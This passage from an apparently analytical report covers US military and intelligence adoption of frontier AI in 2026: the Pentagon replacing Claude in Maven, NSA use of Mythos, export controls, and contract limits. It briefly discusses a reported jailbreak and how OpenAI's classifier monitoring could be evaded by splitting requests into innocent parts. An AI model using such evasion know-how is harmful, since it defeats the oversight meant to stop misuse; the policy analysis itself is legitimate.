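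The move still took longer than planned. The 180 days had already run out when Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Vincent quotes him saying the rest was on track for the end of September. Michael didn't explain whether the 90% measured systems, users or the volume of work. If the easiest systems moved first, the remaining 10% may have been the hardest.

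No official seems to have publicly confirmed that the move is complete. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain activities and the things that Anthropic refuses to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

Michael's claim that Maven's users prefer the new models is weak evidence. He led the failed negotiations and wrote the memo that justified the designation. The comparison was also probably unfair to Claude. An installed Claude model stays the same until a new version replaces it, and the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing. Maven's users were therefore probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model from the winter or earlier, and may have preferred ChatGPT simply because it was newer. Grok's speed matters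 in targeting, but its answers can still be wrong.

Nobody has published a comparison of the models on the same military task. Michael's remarks support, at most, the conclusion that the replacements were good enough for the work to continue.

### Google and Project Maven in 2018

Eight years earlier, another leading developer, Google, had decided to leave the same programme, Project Maven. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying image-recognition software for the project. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." In June the company told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

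The programme continued under Palantir after Google left, and Palantir's platform has since spread to other forces. Poland signed a five-year deal for it on November 27, 2026, and NATO's Allied Command Operations already uses it, according to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

The Pentagon didn't punish Google for leaving Maven. Google's refusal was broader than Anthropic's, since it covered weapons in general, but Google let its contract end rather than asking to stay on its own terms. Anthropic wanted to keep doing the work under its limits, so the Pentagon had to either accept those limits or remove a system it was already using.

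Google also changed its position, dropping the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Ten months later it supplied the first model on GenAI.mil. Its employees had less influence the second time. In 2026 OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies still signed the May agreements for classified work.

### "Someone else will supply it"

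Developers who take military contracts often argue that a rival would do the work if they refused. Whether this is true depends on how much worse the rival's model is and how long it stays worse. On November 30, Amodei estimated that the leading US developers were only a few months apart, according to Fraza's Ukrainian report *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*.

Suppose the rival is three months behind the leader. With the doubling times used earlier, its model can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's (if the length doubles every four months) or 74% as long (if it doubles every seven). But three months later, the rival has a model as good as the one the military gave up. The Pentagon took more than three months to finish switching, so much of the replacement software was probably at least as capable as the Claude it replaced, even if a newer Claude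 would have been better.

Because rival models were nearly as good, the Pentagon lost little capability by replacing Claude. The switch still took work. Officials had to get new models approved for classified networks and connect them to existing software, and some contractors had to rebuild their products. So the Pentagon kept Claude until the replacements were ready, and nobody has reported that Maven was ever without a language model during the switch.

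The Pentagon gave up a leading model over contract terms, and other models took over Claude's work, as the claim about procurement predicts when a buyer loses one frontier supplier. However, the episode is a less demanding test of that claim than it looks, because the Pentagon never had to choose between its contract terms and a clearly better model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he might have tried to compel Anthropic if no substitute had existed. Agencies' interest after the ban in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, also suggests that the government might have tried to keep access to a model it could not replace.

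Rivals have taken on the work that Anthropic was willing to do, but there is no public evidence that any of them has supported the two uses it refused. The Pentagon says it doesn't plan those uses, and OpenAI says its contracts exclude them. One company's refusal has little effect on the military. If all the leading developers held to the same two limits, the Pentagon would have to build its own models or fall back on open-weight ones, which are months behind, and this could hinder it considerably.

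The dispute has probably made a joint refusal by developers less likely. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks, so the next developer to object will have less leverage than Anthropic had. Other companies also saw the consequences of Anthropic's objection. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, according to Judge Lin, and Anthropic warns in its petition that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

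The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, though. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A developer with mostly civilian customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but one that depends on defence contracts probably can't.

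## Did US intelligence stop using a banned company's strongest model?

The Pentagon could replace Claude in Maven because rival models were nearly as good, but it faced a harder choice in cyber operations. On April 7, 2026, about five weeks after the formal designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it had an obvious use for such a model. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had banned the company.

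### How far ahead Mythos was

The best outside measurements of Claude Mythos Preview come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". AppSec Adventures (2026), a blog that summarised the evaluation, gives the main results. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

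The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. It was also made by Anthropic, so an agency that obeyed the ban would have given up the two strongest models on this test.

OpenAI was close behind by mid-May. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview still beat GPT-5.5. The newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second simulation that no earlier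 model had completed. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could be luck.

Mythos was therefore ahead that spring, but probably by only weeks or months. The tests also used simulated networks, and a foreign intelligence service may notice an intruder and respond.

### From testing its own systems to offensive work

Later in April, Axios' *Scoop* on Mythos and the blacklist was the first to report that the NSA was using the model. It relied on two sources, one of whom said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for a wider release, and had named only 12 of them. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Axios couldn't establish what the agency was doing with the model, though most organisations with access were using it to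 search their own systems for weaknesses.

The NSA probably wasn't breaking an order. The six-month phase-out was still running, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the White House's plans to bring Anthropic back noted on April 29 that the Pentagon could still use the company's models during the court case. But a phase-out is meant to give an agency time to replace software it already has, and the NSA was adopting a new model that Anthropic had announced after the ban. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security.

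On May 1, Emil Michael offered a way to reconcile the two positions. He told CNBC that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment,’ Strikes AI Deals*. He said the government had to strengthen its networks because the model was so good at finding and patching vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reported that he used much the same phrase, also about cyber defence, at a Politico conference where he again ruled out Anthropic as a Pentagon vendor.

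In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA's interest in Mythos went beyond defence. Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide the agency's use of it, according to TechSpot's summary. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), though TechSpot attributes this to only one person. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

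It is unclear how far the offensive work had gone. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive uses. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, makes a much stronger claim. None of these summaries establishes that the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation or that Anthropic's engineers had helped with one.

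The two limits that caused the dispute were probably not an obstacle here, since neither covered offensive cyber operations. An exception for the NSA was therefore easier to make than one for, say, an autonomous weapon.

### The export order of June 12

The Commerce Department interrupted the NSA's access in June. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. They would have shut out some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including American ones, and said it had to do so to comply.

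Officials gave more than one reason for the order. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the warning concerned Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order was also motivated by suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

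None of these reasons was an objection to the NSA's work, but parts of the agency still lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people. One said some analysts had been told they would lose access, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

Anthropic says it can't reach a model installed on a government network, so this loss suggests that either the NSA's analysts were using Mythos 5 on computers the company could still cut off, or someone in government told them to stop.

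On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. Fable 5 stayed restricted. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so by then the government was in effect deciding who could use the model at home as well as abroad. The department didn't say how many organisations would get access or how it chose them. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA was one of them, or when its analysts got Mythos 5 back.

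### Senator Warner's claim

In the same month, a remark by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spread widely online. He said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ..." Some people took this to mean that the model had broken into the country's best-protected networks as an attacker would.

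Defense One reports a narrower account, which The Economist's defence editor relayed on X from a US official. The official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses.

The correction comes from a single unnamed official, so it isn't firmly established either. It is still more plausible, because testing internal networks is a normal use for such a model and the NSA has teams that do it. But it leaves out how many systems the testers got into and how much access they started with. A tester who starts inside a network has a much easier job than an outsider. Warner's remark is therefore poor evidence of how much better Mythos was than its rivals.

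The same official said the red teams had since lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that the NSA might keep earlier versions, unless different teams had different arrangements.

### What was reported from August on

By mid-August, the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, officials told The New York Times, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was using them to test the military's network defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official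 who had recently left the government said shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

That phrase is an exaggeration. In AISI's tests in May, GPT-5.5 was not far behind Anthropic's model, and the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. The NSA would still have had a strong tool, though it would have lost its best one and whatever Anthropic's engineers had built around it.

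Meanwhile, the Pentagon wasn't allowing the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or for writing code. Officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had used it now ran on other frontier models. That is higher than Michael's later figure of about 90%, so the officials were either counting something else or rounding up. One official said the ban hadn't cut off the military's access to the most advanced AI, and pointed out that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The NSA still wanted Mythos, even though, if that official was right, the Pentagon could get new models from other suppliers very quickly.

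In mid-July, the Air Force ordered many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. Within a month, it told them to "stand by" and warned that the outcome of the court cases might change the instruction again. A Pentagon official said the new guidance was temporary and the wider ban was absolute. The Air Force may have reversed its order to accommodate contractors who depended on Claude, or because a judge could have struck down the ban after they had rebuilt their software.

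Members of the administration disagreed publicly about Anthropic's standing. Lutnick said in early September that the company had resolved its issues with the administration. Michael replied on social media that the designation remained in force, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026). In November, Michael denied that Claude was in use for "war activities", in remarks carried by Freedom Bunker. His denial does not rule out an experimental programme at the NSA.

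### Did capability beat policy?

The record supports two readings. One is that the NSA got the model it wanted, despite the ban, because the model was better. The other is that the events of June show a government will cut off its own intelligence officers' access to a model when it has another priority.

| Fact | Reading it fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA took up Mythos after the ban | Capability beat policy | Two unnamed sources (Axios) and later unnamed officials (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
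| The NSA explored offensive uses | Capability beat policy | Two unnamed people, through the Financial Times (Paganini) |
| The NSA could use Mythos while the Pentagon removed Claude elsewhere | Capability beat policy | Unnamed officials (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
| The export order led Anthropic to cut off all customers | Policy overrode users | Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's public statement (Axios) |
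| Some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 | Policy overrode users | Two unnamed people (Defense One) |
| The Pentagon kept its ban on Claude for war activities | Policy overrode users | Michael, on the record (Freedom Bunker) |

The department's different treatment of Claude and Mythos is the best evidence for the first reading. The same ban covered both models, but the department removed Claude, for which it had good substitutes, and made an exception for Mythos, which was ahead of the alternatives. The comparison isn't perfect, because Claude was at the centre of the contract dispute and Mythos wasn't, and because an experiment is easier to exempt than a model used throughout Maven.

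The second reading is right that policy interrupted the NSA's work, and that officials either didn't foresee this or accepted it. But the export order is weak evidence that a government would give up using a strong model for spying. Lutnick's controls targeted foreigners, and the NSA seems to have lost access mainly because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. At least two of the reported motives, fear of Chinese access and the wish to secure American systems first, came from a belief that the model was powerful. The NSA may also have kept older versions throughout.

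Every detailed account of the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had an interest in the story. NSA officials wanted to keep the model, and Anthropic benefits when people hear that American intelligence can't do without its product. Still, the agency almost certainly used Mythos after the ban, because several news organisations separately reported the use over four months and the NSA declined the chance to deny it. It is not established that the agency used the model to attack a foreign network.

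The NSA's exemption from the ban fits the claim that governments choose AI models for their capability. But officials granted the exemption, so the NSA wasn't simply ignoring its superiors, and they could withdraw it. No official seems to have said publicly whether the agency kept using Mythos after the appeals court upheld one of the designations in September.

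## Do written policies limit what is bought and used?

The NSA could use Mythos because the officials who had banned Anthropic's products could also grant an exemption. Many written rules on military AI have the same weakness, because whoever wrote them can change them. A rule still limits a military if it holds when someone wants what it forbids, so it matters whether each rule changed before or after customers appeared.

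### Three developers and their military customers

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On January 10, the company removed "military and warfare" in a general rewrite that it said was meant to make the rules easier to remember and apply. The new policy still told users not to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said some national security work fitted OpenAI's mission, such as helping with a contest by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build AI tools that secure open-source software. OpenAI had joined that contest in August 2023. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models under its own terms, had been preparing GPT-4 for a top-secret cloud since about November 2022.

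OpenAI therefore had a military partner before it changed the rule, and the old ban hadn't kept its model out of Microsoft's classified project. OpenAI has since become more open to military work. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones. In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI declines to draw a general line between offensive and defensive operations and says it doesn't categorically exclude either.

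Meta's rules for Llama, its open-weight model, banned military uses and espionage. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version adapted for military planning, the same day, so at least one contractor had started work before the public change. On November 1, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised but could not stop it. The ban restrained only people who chose to obey it, and American contractors were probably the most likely to do so.

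Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025. By then it had been one of the Pentagon's four main cloud suppliers for over two years, under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion. Its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The change came two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, so politics may have influenced the decision as much as sales did.

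In all three cases, the company changed its rule after government demand had appeared but before the Pentagon's large contracts for frontier models in July 2025, so the old rule was gone before it would have blocked much. The timing doesn't prove that the companies made these changes to win contracts. Executives may have sincerely changed their minds about working with the military, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive was behind a change. Anthropic also loosened its rules. In June 2024 it began to allow selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and by late 2025 it had offered to drop all its limits except the two that remain.

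### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. He wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but the framework that came with the memorandum also listed things they must not do with it. They could not, for example:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
- infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone;
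- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Words such as "solely" and "unlawfully" made many of these bans narrow. None of them kept a frontier model out of intelligence analysis or targeting, and Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership within weeks of the signing. The memorandum stayed formally in force until June 5, 2026, so it covered the Maduro raid and the air campaign against Iran. Nobody has shown publicly that the bans kept a model out of either operation, or that either operation violated them.

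Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. The substance changed less than this criticism suggests. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the new order separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" in it.

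NSPM-11's public text contains no comparable list of forbidden uses, but Trump also ordered a classified annex. The order requires agencies to use "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods. But the order sets no failure rate above which an agency must reject a model. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, likes the standard but warns that its value depends on the means of verifying it.

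The order bars agencies from developing or using AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This forbids only what other law already forbids, so it doesn't settle the dispute over bulk data that agencies can buy legally. Nguyen points out that the order also leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful, and he thinks Congress should.

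The instructions on suppliers are more specific. Officials must arrange "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policies. A developer that insists on its own usage policy now risks losing its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises AI providers to watch how these policies turn into contract requirements.

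But agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for "operational imperatives", testing, sharing threat intelligence and other critical work, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The NSA's experimental use of Mythos would fit these grounds well, though no official has said publicly that the agency has an exception. If a banned company has a much better model, an agency therefore has a legal way to keep using it.

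### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023. It permits autonomous weapons under conditions, though people often describe it as a ban. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that the weapon can be used lawfully. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process, though not the legal review.

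The directive exempts many weapons from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how unclear that category is. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts down individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is hard to tell whether the operator or the software selected the targets. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also has no fixed meaning. US officials said in 2016 that they had deliberately left it flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

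Some weapons can do more than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. That requirement might show that policy limits how the drone is used, or it could equally mean that the drone wasn't reliable enough to work unsupervised. The example also concerns specialised software, not a frontier model.

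For commercial language models, the directive's larger gap is that it covers only weapon systems. Maven proposes targets to people who then order strikes, so the Pentagon could put a frontier model into it without the senior review that an autonomous weapon would need. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close this gap. The Pentagon has a strong reason to resist that change, because it would then have to review the software it uses most.

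### The update that was due in September

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the little-known document as now central to the argument over military AI. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an accident, because the US could then lose access to bases abroad.

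The Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive by the end of November. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days of changing the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many weapons the reviews have stopped or delayed.

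The military has already revised another important text, its doctrine on how it selects targets, without telling the public. It approved the new version in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, by Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the unpublished document. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

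A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. But the doctrine came two months before Trump ordered the directive updated, so military planners were already preparing for more autonomy than the department says it allows.

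Pentagon leaders are making long-term plans for autonomous warfare without waiting for a published update to the directive. On September 30, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the acting secretary of the Army ordered work to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", by fiscal 2028. These orders don't break the current directive, which allows development after review.

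### What Congress has done

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. The department must disclose changes to Directive 3000.09 and report regularly through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 also states, as a policy rather than an enforceable ban, that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

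The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a defense secretary could not simply rewrite it. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the system chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the committee left out a separate proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting.

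The committee also told the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. It assigned the job of checking those weapons to the independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds. If Congress passed the rules and approved the cut, the office would have to test more weapons with far less money.

None of this was law by the end of November. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from both chambers were still negotiating a compromise on November 28, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If no compromise becomes law by January 3, 2027, both bills expire, and the Senate committee would probably start again under Jack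 Reed, a Democrat whose own bill supplied much of the autonomy language. The delay may produce stricter rules, but Trump would still have to sign them.

### OpenAI's three limits

OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract hours after the government banned Anthropic for insisting on limits that sounded almost the same as OpenAI's. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without the same problem. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) largely explains how. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes", but may not let it independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

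This limit depends on the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment but not a person's approval of each attack. As written, the contract seems to let the model direct an autonomous weapon that has passed the department's review. Anthropic had asked for a limit that would hold whatever the department decided, but the Pentagon refused.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not change the limit. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive's 2023 version by date, but the sentence on autonomous weapons mentions only "Department policy". Even if a court agreed with OpenAI, the 2023 version would apply, and it already permits autonomous weapons.

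The limit on surveillance is stronger, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it on March 2. It now prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. That covers the gap in the law that had worried Anthropic. The word "deliberate" leaves room for accidental collection, and the contract elsewhere ties the limit to existing law. But the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. They would need a new agreement, which would give OpenAI another chance to refuse.

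OpenAI's third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, is similarly qualified. The contract bars automating only those decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law and policy. In a text that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) said it had long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions "without appropriate human review".

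In July, OpenAI described its contract limits again in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). This time it said flatly that the Pentagon could not use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The more detailed principles it published the same day are looser, saying that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People could decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long. A weapon that chose its own targets within those bounds would be autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. OpenAI calls the principles and the contract consistent, which could be true if the contract is stricter than the principles.

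### Could OpenAI detect a breach?

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits, rather than relying on the Pentagon's word. The model runs only in a cloud, so requests pass through safety software that the company controls. That software includes classifiers, programs that label a request as permitted or suspect, and OpenAI says it can update them and use them for this check. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow.

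These are better protections than a usage policy alone. They would probably catch an open request to compile files on thousands of Americans. They would be less useful against a user who divides the work into innocent-looking parts, or when the purpose depends on how the answer is used. A request to rank ten vehicles by the threat they pose looks the same whether an officer will read the list or a drone will act on it. The argument about the cloud also has a gap, because a model in a data centre could send commands to weapons by radio, or plan their attacks before launch, without running on them.

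Secrecy makes breaches even harder to detect. On a network cut off from the internet, OpenAI's classifiers would have to run inside the closed facility, and only people with the right clearance could examine what they flagged. An engineer who discovered a breach could report it through approved channels but could not legally tell the press. In its July principles, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited", which is a more modest claim than it made in February.

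NSPM-11 bars suppliers from degrading or modifying a system without approval. If a classifier update started blocking requests that the Pentagon considered lawful, officials could object that it degraded the system. OpenAI said in February that it kept full control of its safety software, but neither side has said publicly how that fits with the June order.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

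OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms. But that would not undo the breach, and the company might still have to leave the model running while the Pentagon found a replacement, as happened with Claude. OpenAI would also risk the treatment Anthropic received. An executive would need to be very sure of the evidence, which would be secret, before ending the contract.

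A lawsuit would face the same problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to resolve a contract dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft because ruling on one side's defence would have exposed state secrets. OpenAI could complain privately to the department or to members of Congress, which might work if officials wanted to keep it as a supplier. The company says that many of these questions belong to the democratic process and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. That makes sense because a legal limit would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

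Amodei's phrase "safety theater" is too harsh for the March language on surveillance, which addresses a real gap in the law. It is a fairer description of the limit on weapons, which adds little to the Pentagon's own rules.

### Which rules changed what the military did

The table also includes two measures from the dispute over Anthropic, because they had the clearest effects on use. Both restricted access to particular models and left the military free to do the same work with other models. No public case shows a written limit on a type of use keeping a stronger commercial model out of a military or intelligence job. Such a case could easily stay secret, however, because nobody outside would hear of a lawyer turning down a request on a classified network.

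| Rule | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" | OpenAI removed it in January 2024, after joining DARPA's contest | Rewritten |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Meta made an exception for US agencies in November 2024 | Rewritten |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Palantir took over Maven, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 | May have delayed Google's return, then rewritten |
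| Supply chain risk designation of Anthropic | The Pentagon moved most classified work from Claude to rival models by September 2026 | Prevented much use of one company's model, after a delay |
| Export order of June 12, 2026 | Parts of the NSA reportedly lost Mythos 5 | Interrupted or delayed a use |
| NSM-25's list of prohibited uses | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 | Rewritten, and its earlier effect cannot be judged |
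| NSPM-11's rules on testing and surveillance | Agencies have published no results | Cannot be judged |
| NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts | No termination or waiver under it is publicly known | Cannot be judged |
| Directive 3000.09 | No offensive autonomous weapon is known to be in US service, but the reviews are secret | Cannot be judged, with an update ordered |
| Senate proposals on autonomy and nuclear launch | Congress had not enacted them by the end of November | Cannot be judged |
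| OpenAI's three contract limits | No breach is publicly known, and outsiders could not detect one | Cannot be judged |

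## Do other states make the same choice?

An American agency can buy a frontier model from a company that answers to American law, but most other governments have no frontier supplier under their own law. They have to choose between a stronger model that a foreign company or government could withdraw and a weaker one that they can run themselves. Their choices are a useful test of the claim about procurement because they have a serious reason to turn down the stronger model.

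| State or alliance | Commercial models | Reported use | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, some Qwen and iFlytek, earlier Meta's Llama | Requests for intelligence, command and drone tools | The best models it could run itself |
| Israel | Microsoft's and OpenAI's | Processing intercepted communications | Leading American products, alongside its own targeting software |
| Britain | Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and others | Safety testing | American models, on American terms |
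| France | Mistral's, and other open-weight models | Arms contracts, naval planning, robots | A domestic supplier and French computers |
| NATO | Unnamed language models inside Maven | Battlefield data and targeting | An American product |
| Ukraine | Google's Gemma | A national language model | An American open-weight model |
| Russia | Alibaba's Qwen | Malicious software | A Chinese open-weight model |

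### China

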